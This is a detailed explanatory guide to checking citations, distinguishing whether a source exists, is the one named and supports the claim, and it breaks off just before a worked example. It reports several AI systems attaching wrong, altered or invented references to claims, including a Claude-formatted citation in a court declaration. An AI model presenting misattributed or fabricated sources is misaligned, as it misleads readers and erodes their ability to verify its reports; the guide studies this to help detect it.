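# Checks that confirm a source exists but not that it supports the claim

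## What a citation check can and cannot show

A citation links a statement to a document that should support it. Readers use citations to verify what they read, and authors use them to credit earlier work. Checking a citation involves several separate tests. The quickest, opening the link, can show that the document exists but not that it supports the statement. Medical researchers have counted misreported sources since the 1980s, and the subject matters more now that AI systems write answers and whole reports full of links to real documents.

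In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gives an example from an audit of AI systems answering biomedical questions. Asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, a model wrote that efficacy had remained at about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19, and it cited PubMed record 34407296. PubMed is an index of biomedical papers that gives each record its own number, so anyone can look this one up in seconds. The record exists, but it belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the model named the right trial in its prose but gave the wrong record number.

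A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Without outside sources, it answers from what it learned in training, which Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare to a closed-book exam in *Hallucination-Free?*. With web retrieval, software searches for relevant pages and gives the model their text before it answers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes deep research agents, which search many times, reading results and looking for gaps, and then write a report of several pages with citations. The model in Jeong's example had PubMed among its search tools and still attached the wrong record.

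### The four questions

An existence check tests whether a cited link, identifier or title leads to a real document. An identity check tests whether that document is the one the reference describes, with the same title, authors, venue and year. A support check tests whether the document backs the claim attached to it. The model cited PubMed record 34407296 as a vaccine trial, but the record is for an eye study. The citation passes the existence check because the record is real, but it fails the identity check because theest study is a different one, and it fails the support check because an eye study cannot back a claim about vaccine efficacy.

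Nobody can tell from the citation alone whether the claim is true. The figure matches the six-month results for the BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) reports 91.3% efficacy (95% confidence interval, 89.0 to 93.2) among participants with no evidence of earlier infection.

Whether a cited page exists does not show whether the claim is correct. One report in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, correctly states that Synopsys acquired Ansys for $35 billion. The evaluators could not find the cited page anywhere, even in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and concluded that it had never existed. That is slightly too strong, because the archive does not hold every page, but either way a reader cannot use the citation to check the deal. Another report in the benchmark states that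 the UK competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. It cites the authority's own page on the case, which exists and is the right page, but the timetable there lists 3 November as the closing date.

Court filings illustrate these failures well because a legal citation combines a case name, a volume or database number and often a page, and any of these can be wrong. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) collected examples from US courts in *Who Checks the Citations?*. One plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case. An attorney cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. A reviewer who looked up that number would have found a real decision and might well have stopped there. A third filing correctly named a real decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, but credited it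 with a point about pleading defamation that the decision does not contain.

When a citation includes a direct quotation, a checker also needs to compare its wording with the source. To build a test set, Liu and colleagues took accurate quotations and replaced one or two words with synonyms, which left the meaning intact. A quotation altered this way still supports the claim but misquotes the source.

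### Supported and true

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines precisely when a source supports a statement. A statement *s* is attributable to the passage or passages *P* offered as its source if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The statement must be understandable on its own once the reader knows the date.

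Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more than matching words. A Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968) supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, although the reader has to calculate his age. The statement "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until somebody specifies who and when. The reader may also need background knowledge. Running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films support a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, but only for a reader who knows that those three films make up the trilogy.

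Rashkin and colleagues deliberately use the words "according to" to exclude truth from their test. They don't judge whether a statement is factual because that would also require assessing the source's quality. A false claim can therefore pass the test if a false source supports it.

In an experiment in Sweden in early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and described it in two blog posts and two reports on a preprint server, a site for studies that have not been peer reviewed. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, chatbots began to present the condition as real, and some scientists cited the preprints. Until the server took the reports down, a sentence that treated bixonimania as a real illness and linked to one of them could have passed the existence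 check, the identity check and a support check on the relevant passage.

Reading the whole document would have helped. At least one of the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up", and the team had thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. A support check does not formally test whether a source is true, but someone who reads the whole source has a fair chance of noticing that it is worthless, unlike someone who only searches the page for a matching sentence.

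| Claim and cited source | Does the source exist? | Is it the one named? | Does it support the claim? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine efficacy of about 91%, PubMed 34407296 | Yes | No | No | Roughly |
| Synopsys acquiring Ansys for $35 billion, missing web page | No | Nothing to compare | Nothing to read | Yes |
| Amazon investigation closed in February 2024, UK government page | Yes | Yes | Not the date | Not the date |
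| Bixonimania is a real illness, preprint | Yes, until removal | Yes | Yes, in the relevant passage | No |

When a claim describes what its source says, being supported by the source and being true are nearly the same. If a brief says "The court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* emphasized this rule" and the decision lacks the rule, the statement is false. The same holds for any sentence that reports what a study found. This is part of why courts take misrepresented sources so seriously. A lawyer cites a decision to show what the law is, and Liu and colleagues treat misrepresenting a real case as equivalent to making up law.

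### Why a wrong citation matters when the claim is right

The figure in the vaccine example was about right, but a reader can't tell that from the citation. Jeong describes a citation as the audit trail a reader follows, and this one leads to an eye study. A reader who trusts the figure is therefore trusting the model, even though the link suggests that a source supports it.

The wrong link also hid a small error in an otherwise sound claim. The model wrote that efficacy "remained" at about 91%, but the trial's abstract gives 91.3% as the figure for the whole six months and reports a gradual decline over that time. With the right link, a reader could have opened the paper and seen that it only partly supported the sentence.

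The wrong citation also gives the eye researchers credit that belongs to the trial's researchers. Jeong also suggests that a wrong citation with a working link may do more harm than an obvious fabrication, since readers may trust a claim more when the link opens. This is plausible, but Jeong offers it as a hypothesis and did not measure readers' trust.

Even a successful support check cannot show whether the model used the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when a user asks for the capital of Germany. The model may have taken the answer from a retrieved document, or it may have produced the answer from training and then found a document that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization. The text and the citation are identical in both cases. The difference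 hardly matters to someone who only wants to know the capital, but it matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to rely on the system where its sources and its training disagree.

### Names for the errors

The vocabulary in this field is confusing, mostly because "citation error" has a narrow meaning in medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) explains that it usually refers to mistakes in the reference, such as a misspelled author name or a wrong page number. "Bibliographic error" is a clearer name for these. A quotation error is a citation whose source does not support the claim attached to it, even if the text doesn't quote the source directly.

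Researchers usually grade quotation errors as major if the source does not support the claim, or minor if a detail is wrong but does not contradict the claim. Baethge and Jergas take an example of each from an early investigation by De Lacey and colleagues. In the major error, some authors stated that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that never mention the syndrome. In the minor error, others wrote "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

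The line between major and minor errors is not fixed, and Baethge and Jergas acknowledge that no universal definition exists. The wrong month on the Amazon page is a minor error if the point of the sentence is that the authority closed its investigation, but a major one if the sentence belongs to a timeline of Amazon's legal troubles, where the date is the point. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* has a finer scheme that helps a little. It divides major errors by whether the source contradicts the claim, is irrelevant to it (as the eye study plainly is) or fails to substantiate it, and its minor categories include oversimplification and misquotation.

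A secondary quotation cites a work for a finding that the work only reports from another source, as when an author cites a review article for a figure that came from an original trial. Many researchers count this as an error because the reader does not find the claim in its original form and credit goes to the reviewers instead of the people who produced the data. Baethge and Jergas add that secondary quotations are often inaccurate. Still, the information may be correct, so *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* separates such "source errors" from "content errors", which are mistakes of fact.

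It also matters what is counted, because one reference can be cited for several claims in an article and support only some of them. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier review by Baethge and Jergas, found that some studies count errors per reference and others per quotation, meaning each place where the article cites the source. Each support check covers one claim and its source, so a reference that appears three times needs three checks.

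In AI output, a fabricated reference points to a document that does not exist, while an unsupported citation points to a real document that does not support the claim. Jeong calls an unsupported citation a "wrong-paper" citation, and some legal researchers call it "misgrounded". The popular word "hallucination" does not distinguish between the two problems. Magesh and colleagues apply it to any response that contains incorrect information or falsely asserts that a source supports a proposition. They also point out that companies selling legal research tools often don't define the word. A promise of "hallucination-free" citations could therefore mean only that every link leads to a real case.

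### Why checks tend to stop at existence

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI-written reports in three steps of rising difficulty. The first fetches the link and records 1 if readable content comes back and 0 if not, which requires no language model or judgment. The second checks whether the page is on the same topic as the claim. The third compares the facts, numbers and dates in the claim with the page, using a model judge, a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim. Onweller and colleagues had to review 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand before relying on it. The Amazon page would pass the first two steps and fail the third.

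The first two steps are surface checks, which test an easily observed property as a proxy for whether the source supports the claim. Even existence is not always easy to establish. Liu and colleagues note that verifying a citation can take significant time when the case does not exist, because the searcher has to keep looking. A failed link check is also ambiguous, since a paywall or a timeout produces the same 0 as an invented address.

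Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more work than checking that it exists. The checker first needs access to the full document, which litigants without a lawyer often lack when a decision is in a subscription database. They then have to find the passage, read it and decide whether it is close enough to the claim. Baethge and Jergas write that there is no gold standard for that decision and that it always involves personal judgement, although in their experience checking a quotation is often straightforward once the source is at hand.

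## Checking that the source exists and is the one named

The existence check and the identity check usually need the same search, so it makes sense to do them together. There are four steps:

1. Open the link or look up the identifier, and read the title of whatever comes up. Many papers have a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the publisher's page.
2. Search for the title in several indexes, even if the link worked. Crossref, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar cover most academic papers, and PubMed covers biomedicine.
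3. Compare the title, authors, venue, year and identifier with the record, one at a time.
4. Write down "found", "not found" or "could not tell". If a record matches only in part, list the fields that differ.

The title search matters even when the link works, because the link may lead to the wrong document, as in Jeong's vaccine example. A search for the trial would have found the intended paper.

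Some differences between a reference and its record are harmless. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets reasonable rules for its automated checker. The title has to match closely, author names can vary in the usual ways, such as initials for first names, and the venue and year can differ if a preprint later came out in a journal. The last allowance is important in some fields. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) sampled 250 papers on quantum computing and found that 112 existed both as a journal article and as a preprint on arXiv.

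One matching record proves that a document exists, but failed searches can't prove that it doesn't. CiteTracer, a detector that Li, Lin and Ma (2026) describe in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, therefore stops searching as soon as it has enough evidence that a reference is real. It looks first in a store of references it has already verified, then follows any link, then queries eight academic sources and finally searches the web. Only doubtful references go through every stage.

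### Why "could not tell" is a separate result

Databases often limit how many requests a program can send and refuse the rest. Jeong's first pass counted these refusals as missing records, which overstated fabrication more than tenfold. The corrected audit retried temporary failures and counted a citation as fabricated only if the database returned an empty record. About 35 of 4,863 citations (0.7%) met that standard. GLM-5.1 invented about 15% of its identifiers, mostly clinical trial registry numbers, while the other two models invented almost none.

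An audit of 50 survey papers about language models needed an even larger correction. Its first version reported that 17.0% of citations could not be resolved and treated this as evidence of widespread fabrication. İlter (2026, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*) repeated the audit and found that the software had caused most of the problem. When it read references from PDF text, it added stray characters to the ends of valid DOIs, which then failed to resolve. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

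The second audit used the authors' source files, did not treat a failed lookup as proof that a reference didn't exist, and resolved doubtful cases by hand. It found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check, or 0.14%. The first audit had missed all 13, and the 939 citations it called phantoms were all false alarms.

Web links cause the same trouble. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested links in bulk, including 15,273 citations to Reddit from GPT-5.1. Reddit blocks bulk requests, although its pages load normally one at a time. The paper counted all the Reddit links as working and reported that 8.47% of GPT-5.1's links failed. If it had counted the blocked pages as dead, the figure would have been 26.71%.

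Noting why a check was inconclusive is helpful. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a model judge reviewed 6,852 citations that an earlier check had marked as real and called 2.74% of them unverifiable. In about a quarter of those cases, the judge mentioned a refused request, a cookie notice or a page that would not load in its reasoning. A person with a browser or a library subscription could probably resolve many of these. The rest include citations that remain undecidable even with the page open.

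### How common fabricated references are

In the largest count, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Software extracted each title and searched for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and repaired badly extracted titles. That left 1.54% unmatched, and a Google Scholar search found some of those.

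Some references failed to match long before anyone wrote papers with language models, so Zhao and colleagues measured how far the unmatched rate rose above its baseline from the period up to late 2022, rather than labelling individual references as fabricated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law.

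Zhao and colleagues use these rates to estimate that there were 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections in 2025. The monthly data end in August, so the total assumes that the trend continued to December, and "about 147,000" would be fairer. The true number is probably higher. The method checks only titles, so it misses references that pair a real title with invented authors. It also accepts a title that several other papers have cited, so a fabricated reference can pass once other authors have copied it.

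The evidence that language models caused the rise in fabricated references is indirect but fairly strong. The rate was stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and rose fastest from mid-2024. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate was higher where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44).

Most affected papers contain only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with some, but no more than 10%, of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A reader who looks up three references and finds all three has learned little about the others. Journal review does not remove many bad references. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there.

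Li and colleagues collected 807 fabricated citations from 647 papers that the chairs of ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, rejected without review for containing them. That is an average of about 1.2 per paper, though the chairs may not have listed every fabricated citation in a paper they were already rejecting.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, confirmed each fabricated reference by hand. They started with 113,588 references from 5,225 computing education papers published since 2021. Automated matching and a first round of manual coding reduced these to 464 suspicious references, which the researchers then searched for individually. They counted a reference as fabricated only if repeated searches found no matching valid publication and it contained details they could show to be false.

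Thirty references met that standard, in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's main symposium, the count rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers in the proceedings had at least one. Dividing 30 by 113,588 would give a misleadingly low rate, because software could not match 73,968 of the references to the publisher's library, and the researchers followed up only the 904 of those that seemed to cite a computing-education venue.

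### References that are partly real

Of the 30 fabricated references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 13 seemed to be entirely invented. The other 17 were hybrids, with a real title but false authors, venue or year. One cites "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", a real paper, with the correct venue and a DOI that leads to it. But it lists David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox as the authors, who are well known in the field but did not write the paper. The reference passes the first two steps of the procedure and fails only when somebody checks the authors.

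All 17 hybrids contained at least one false author name, and seven also contained at least one correct name. A quick glance at the author list is therefore risky, since a familiar surname may be correct while the others are not. Software can miss hybrids too. İlter classed nine of the 13 fabricated references in the survey papers as hybrids, and an automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine.

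Zhao and colleagues cite earlier estimates that hybrids, which pair real titles with wrong details, are a minor problem compared with invented titles. The two manual audits suggest otherwise, since hybrids made up more than half of the cases in each. But both samples are small, and Denny and colleagues searched specifically for mismatched authors, which would raise the share of hybrids they found.

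Rao and Callison-Burch studied how often models get the details wrong when the paper is real and the user names it. They gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for a BibTeX entry for each, the format in which many researchers store references. The models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited older ones. If the models had relied fully on their searches, a paper's age and fame should have mattered much less.

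The errors followed two patterns. In one, the authors, title and venue were all wrong, because the model had in effect described another paper. In the other, a single detail such as a page number was wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch also note that earlier studies found the title to be the most reliable field and the DOI the least reliable. This is awkward for anyone checking references, because the title is also the natural thing to search for.

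A better way to produce a reference is to copy it from a database. Rao and Callison-Burch wrote a tool, clibib, that takes an identifier and fetches the publisher's record without using a language model. When the models revised their entries against these records, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The models still left or introduced some errors, so the revised entries also needed checking.

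### Concord v. Anthropic

A court case from May 2025 shows how a careful reader can miss a hybrid reference. Concord and other music publishers were suing the AI company Anthropic over copyright, and the two sides disagreed about how large a sample of users' exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, the company had to hand over. Anthropic filed a declaration on the sample size by Olivia Chen, one of its data scientists, and a footnote in it cited an article in *The American Statistician*.

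The article was real, and its title begins "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events". Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke wrote it. It was relevant because it recommends a relative margin of error between 10% and 50% for rare events, and Chen had proposed 25%. A colleague at the law firm Latham & Watkins had found it through a Google search. Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer for Anthropic, explained in *Dukanovic Decl. Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) that she then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the correct journal, year and link, but a nonexistent title and the wrong authors.

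The firm did check the citation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Seemingly Nonexistent Citation in Anthropic Expert's Declaration* (2025) reproduces Dukanovic's account. The firm's reviewers clicked the link, read the article and confirmed that it supported Chen's statement. They corrected the volume and page numbers but did not notice that the title and authors were wrong. They also missed two smaller changes Claude had made to other references, where "Computing Necessary Sample Size" had become "Sample Size Estimation" and the company Windward Environmental had become "Lower Windward Environmental".

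The citation therefore passed the existence and support checks but failed the identity check. This is the reverse of the usual worry, that reviewers confirm a source exists but never read it. A plausible explanation is that the reviewers opened the link to see whether the article backed the claim, which didn't require them to compare its title with the one in the footnote.

The other side found the error differently. PYMNTS reported that one of the supposed authors had said the paper did not exist. Before Anthropic explained what had happened, The Volokh Conspiracy had also concluded that no such article seemed to exist, because a search for the title found nothing. Someone who searches for an invented title can easily conclude that a real but badly described source doesn't exist.

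Dukanovic called it an honest citation mistake. The publishers replied in *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) that nobody disputed that the declaration contained false information generated by Claude. In her order of 23 May, as quoted by Libertarian Guide, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called the reference "a plain and simple AI hallucination". But she also acknowledged that the article existed, the link was right and a person had found it, so the lawyers had not handed their judgement over to a machine.

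Her remaining concern was the manual check. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert's Report, Citing AI Error* (2025) quotes her as saying it was unclear how such an error "could have escaped correction" if a person had checked the citation. She struck the paragraph and wrote that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025) adds that this affected her decision on the sample size. Anthropic had asked for 1 million records and the publishers for 25 million, and she ordered 5 million.

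### How well automated detectors work

Several programs now carry out the four steps automatically. To test them, Shi and colleagues built two collections of references. For the first, they created 2,500 false references by altering the title, authors or other details in genuine ones. The second contains 467 false references they found in real manuscripts and 2,889 genuine ones. The table shows how often each program caught a false reference and how often it wrongly flagged a genuine one.

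| System | False references caught, altered set | Genuine ones flagged, altered set | False references caught, real manuscripts | Genuine ones flagged, real manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero (commercial detector) | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

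Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as consistent, but that is hard to accept for false alarms, because GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in the altered set and nearly half of those in real manuscripts. Newer models have replaced the general-purpose ones in the table, so the exact figures are dated, but the gap is still a good reason to distrust a detector tested only on tidy references.

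When fabrication is rare, even a 5% rate of false alarms means that most flagged references are genuine. Suppose someone runs CiteAudit on 10,000 references of which 0.39% are fabricated, the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. It would catch about 37 of the 39 fabricated references and wrongly flag more than 500 genuine ones, so only about one in 15 flagged references would be fabricated. Some of the other flags would still be useful, because CiteAudit also looks for wrong venues and years, which are probably more common than invented titles.

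Li and colleagues tested CiteTracer on the rejected ICLR papers, where it labelled 796 of the 807 fabricated citations as hallucinated and the other 11 as uncertain. That set contains only fabricated citations, so it doesn't measure how often CiteTracer labels genuine ones as hallucinated. Their artificial test set gives some idea of that error rate. CiteTracer labelled 34 of 1,023 genuine references as hallucinated when it read them from BibTeX files, and 69 of 1,015 when it extracted them from PDFs.

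Each false reference in the same test has one altered field, and some alterations were harder to spot than others. Working from PDFs, GPT-5.5 identified 96% of the wrong identifiers but only 77% of the wrong author lists and 72% of the wrong titles. Claude 4.7 Opus identified 97% of the wrong identifiers and about half of the wrong author lists. CiteTracer identified at least 95% of every type. Real fabrications should be easier to catch, since those CiteTracer detected in the rejected papers had 2.24 kinds of error on average.

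A checker can also guess from the reference alone whether the source exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) collected 69,557 citations from ten models and trained a program to separate fabricated references from real ones by their wording and format. The most useful clue was the number of authors, because fabricated references listed fewer (1.81 on average). Given one fabricated and one real reference, the program would rate the fabricated one as more suspicious about 88% of the time, or 83% for models it had not seen in training. These ratings may help a reviewer decide which references to check first, but the program also rates genuine papers with one author as suspicious.

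### Common false alarms

Names cause many mismatches. An author may publish as Katherine and appear in a reference as Kate, and a name from another alphabet may have several spellings. Databases also corrupt names. Denny and colleagues found that a publisher's records listed an author named Chesñevar as "Ches nevar", although the printed paper had the name right.

Denny and colleagues examined 828 references because the authors did not seem to match. The largest group, 229 references, were correct in the paper itself but wrong in the publisher's data. Another 188 were acceptable variations, and 150 were committee reports, which people cite in many different ways. In 225 cases the author list contained an error or a possible fabrication, but most often the writer had left out a co-author. Before accusing anyone, a checker should open the PDF and read the reference as printed.

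Blog posts, software repositories and news articles are often missing from academic indexes. When Zhao and colleagues removed non-academic entries from their unmatched references, the unmatched share fell from 4.9% to 2.33%, so more than half of the apparent failures were non-academic sources. A checker has to search the web for these. Li and colleagues recommend inspecting them manually, along with page numbers or publishers that no index records. If a database doesn't list a page number, that is not evidence that the one in the reference is wrong.

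Dead links are harder to settle because pages move and websites close. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* used the Wayback Machine to separate pages that had once existed from addresses a model had probably invented. This method can go wrong because the archive never saved some real pages, and an invented address may match an old one. If a link is dead and the archive has no copy, the checker should search for the title and author. If the reference gives neither, the checker should record the result as "could not tell".

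## Checking by hand that the source supports the claim

Once the right document is open, the checker can compare it with the text that cites it. A careful support check has five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate claims.
2. Decide which of those claims the citation covers.
3. Find the passage in the full text that bears on each claim.
4. Compare the claim with the passage on subject, population, number, direction, strength and conditions.
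5. Record a verdict for each claim: supported, partly supported, contradicted, not found or no access. Copy the passage next to the verdict.

Five life-science students followed similar steps for *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, which collects 3,063 citations to 100 biomedical papers. For each citation, they marked the text that discussed the cited paper, looked for up to five matching passages in that paper, and then chose a verdict.

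The first step is to split each sentence into separate claims, because a checker who finds support for one claim can easily approve the whole sentence. A workable rule is to split wherever one part could be false while the rest stayed true. For example, "The drug reduced pain and caused no side effects" contains two claims. Each claim has to keep the details that limit it, so if the sentence opens with "In children", both claims are about children.

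Splitting a claim into parts also keeps a checker from stopping at the first error. Baethge and Jergas found five studies that counted the errors in each faulty citation, and the average was 1.15. Many other studies recorded only the first error, which is not always the most serious.

### How much a citation covers

A citation at the end of a paragraph might cover the whole paragraph or only the last sentence. Assigning each citation only to its own sentence usually works. In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, this would have captured about 90% of the sentences that students thought were about the cited paper. It also reveals claims that have no source, which a broader reading would attribute to the nearest citation.

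Assuming that a citation covers only its own sentence is unfair to a writer who summarises one study over four sentences and cites it once at the end. A sensible compromise is to include earlier sentences as long as they clearly describe the same study, stopping at a new subject or another citation. A citation that directly follows a clause in mid-sentence normally covers only that clause.

Sometimes only the author can tell what a citation was meant to support. The students counted these unclear citations separately, and they were the most common error, at 417 of the 3,063 citations (13.6%). The problem often arose when a writer cited several papers together, as in "[2–5]". A checker should record that the coverage is unclear and, if possible, ask the author. Baethge and Jergas advise placing each reference directly at the claim, not at the end of the sentence or paragraph, which would prevent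 many of these cases.

A few citations are attached to claims that no earlier source could support. Gazendam, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Quotation Errors in High-Impact-Factor Orthopaedic and Sports Medicine Journals*, checked 250 citations and found three in which the writers cited an older paper for something they had done in their own study. Such a citation may still be useful if it shows where a method came from, in which case the checker confirms that the older paper describes the method.

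### Several sources for one sentence

Writers often put two or more references after a sentence because each supports a different part. Gazendam and colleagues allowed for this by counting a citation in a group as fully substantiated if it supported at least part of the claim and the other references supported the rest.

This is fair to the writer, but the checker has to read every source in the group before passing any of them. The rule also makes grouped citations look better. Gazendam and colleagues found full support for 124 of 137 grouped citations (91%) and 92 of 113 single ones (81%), and they acknowledge that their lenient rule may explain part of the difference.

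The wording of a sentence can show whether it is enough for the cited sources to support it together. If the sentence reads "the drug reduces pain and improves sleep", one source may cover pain and the other sleep. If it reads "four trials found that the drug reduces pain", all four sources have to report that result.

Sources cited together may not support a claim when the writer has combined their findings into a conclusion that appears in none of them. Suppose one paper shows that a drug lowers cholesterol and another shows that people with lower cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. Together they do not show that the drug prevents heart attacks, because it might have other effects that cancel the benefit. Adding up numbers from several sources does not raise this doubt, because any reader can repeat the sum.

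### Abstract or full text

Abstracts are not fully reliable summaries of their papers, so reading only the abstract is a risky way to check a claim. It can be appealing because abstracts are short, usually free, and contain the main findings, which are often what people cite. Siebers (2002), in *Data in abstracts of research articles*, concluded that many abstracts in the biomedical literature contain inconsistent data. *Reporting quality of abstracts and inconsistencies with full text articles* lists later reviews that found mismatches between abstracts and articles in spine surgery, physical therapy and other fields. Conference abstracts, which describe preliminary work, were more prone to mismatches.

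Abstracts also leave out much of what a checker needs, such as who could take part in a study or what happened in the comparison group. A checker who has read only the abstract can provisionally mark a claim "supported" but never "not found", because the claim may appear elsewhere in the article. If only the abstract is available, the record should say so. If the abstract and the article give different numbers, the checker should record both.

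Even when the full text is available, the evidence may be in a table, a figure or a supplementary file. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* left out such citations and notes that they are fairly common. A checker who searches only the running text will wrongly mark some of these claims as "not found".

Searching a paper for keywords is quicker than reading all of it, and often finds the support. Reading the whole paper is safer when the search finds nothing, since the source may use other words, or when the passage depends on earlier definitions. The students read each paper carefully before judging the citations to it, but they had a median of 27 citations to judge per paper. Someone checking a single report will rarely have that many citations to the same paper.

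### Comparing the claim with the passage

The table gives a real example of each kind of mismatch. The memory and abscess examples come from De Lacey and colleagues' 1985 study of medical journals, the blood lead example from *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, and the last two from Gazendam and colleagues.

| Point to compare | Claim in the citing text | What the source contains |
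|---|---|---|
| Subject | Immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome | No mention of the syndrome |
| Population | The people studied had less lead in their blood than is usual in patients with poor kidney function | A study of rats |
| Number | 42 patients | 42 abscesses in 40 patients |
| Direction | The same claim about blood lead, which suggests that low levels are reassuring | Kidney function stayed poor after lead levels fell to normal |
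| Strength | Exercise tests should last 8 to 12 minutes to give a reliable result | One small study, of five healthy men |
| Conditions | Surgeons should operate when only the outer ankle bone is broken | A study of ankles broken on both sides |

A keyword search would have caught the Korsakoff error quickly, as long as the checker also tried other names for the condition. It would not have caught the error about the abscesses. Anyone who searched that source for "42" would have found the number and might not have noticed what it counted. A number in the claim has to match the source in unit, group and time period as well as value.

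The strength of a claim is often the hardest point to judge, because the differences are of degree. "Is associated with" is weaker than "causes", and "may" is weaker than "does". *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* classes it as a minor error to generalise a finding or draw a conclusion that the original researchers were unwilling to draw. One of its examples is a paper that reported no association between vitamin A in the blood and later cancer, but cited a study of breast cancer only. Calling this minor seems lenient, since the study provides no evidence about lung cancer, for example.

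### Partial support and the other verdicts

"Partly supported" can mean that the source supports one claim in a sentence but not another, or that it supports a single claim apart from one wrong detail. Splitting the sentence into its claims and judging each one separately removes the first meaning.

When an article gets a detail from its source wrong, Gazendam and colleagues ask whether the error defeats the purpose of the citation. For example, they call a claim partially substantiated if the article gives the share of patients with ankle fractures who develop arthritis as 10% and the source gives 14%. Their distinction is close to the usual one between minor and major errors.

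This approach separates small slips from serious misrepresentation, but the checker has to guess what the citation is for, as with the wrong closing date for the Amazon investigation. A stricter checker could count every discrepancy as an error, which takes less judgement but treats a rounded figure the same as an invented one. Recording "partly supported" and writing out the difference ("claim 10%, source 14%") is probably best, because readers can then decide how much it matters.

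Loose wording raises a similar problem. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* discusses sentences of the form "for a long time psychiatrists have debated" some question, followed by references. Its authors had accepted papers that were only examples of the debate, although strictly such a sentence needs a source that describes a long debate. They concluded that most other researchers had been similarly generous. That seems reasonable for background remarks, though a handful of recent papers would not show that the debate has been long.

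"Contradicted" and "not found" should stay separate because they need different evidence. For "contradicted", the checker has to point to a passage that conflicts with the claim. "Not found" describes the whole document, so the checker should note what they read or searched. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* made the same distinction when its two authors graded 50 texts that cite one 2020 paper. They used separate labels, "incorrect/opposite finding" and "fact not found", and added notes explaining each discrepancy.

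"No access" means nobody has checked whether the source supports the claim. It does not count against the claim, but it should not count in its favour either, even if the link works and the title sounds right. When the source supports a claim only by citing another work, the checker can record "supported", note that the support is a secondary quotation, and then look for the original.

### A worked example

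The following sentence, the trial it cites and all the numbers are invented for illustration:

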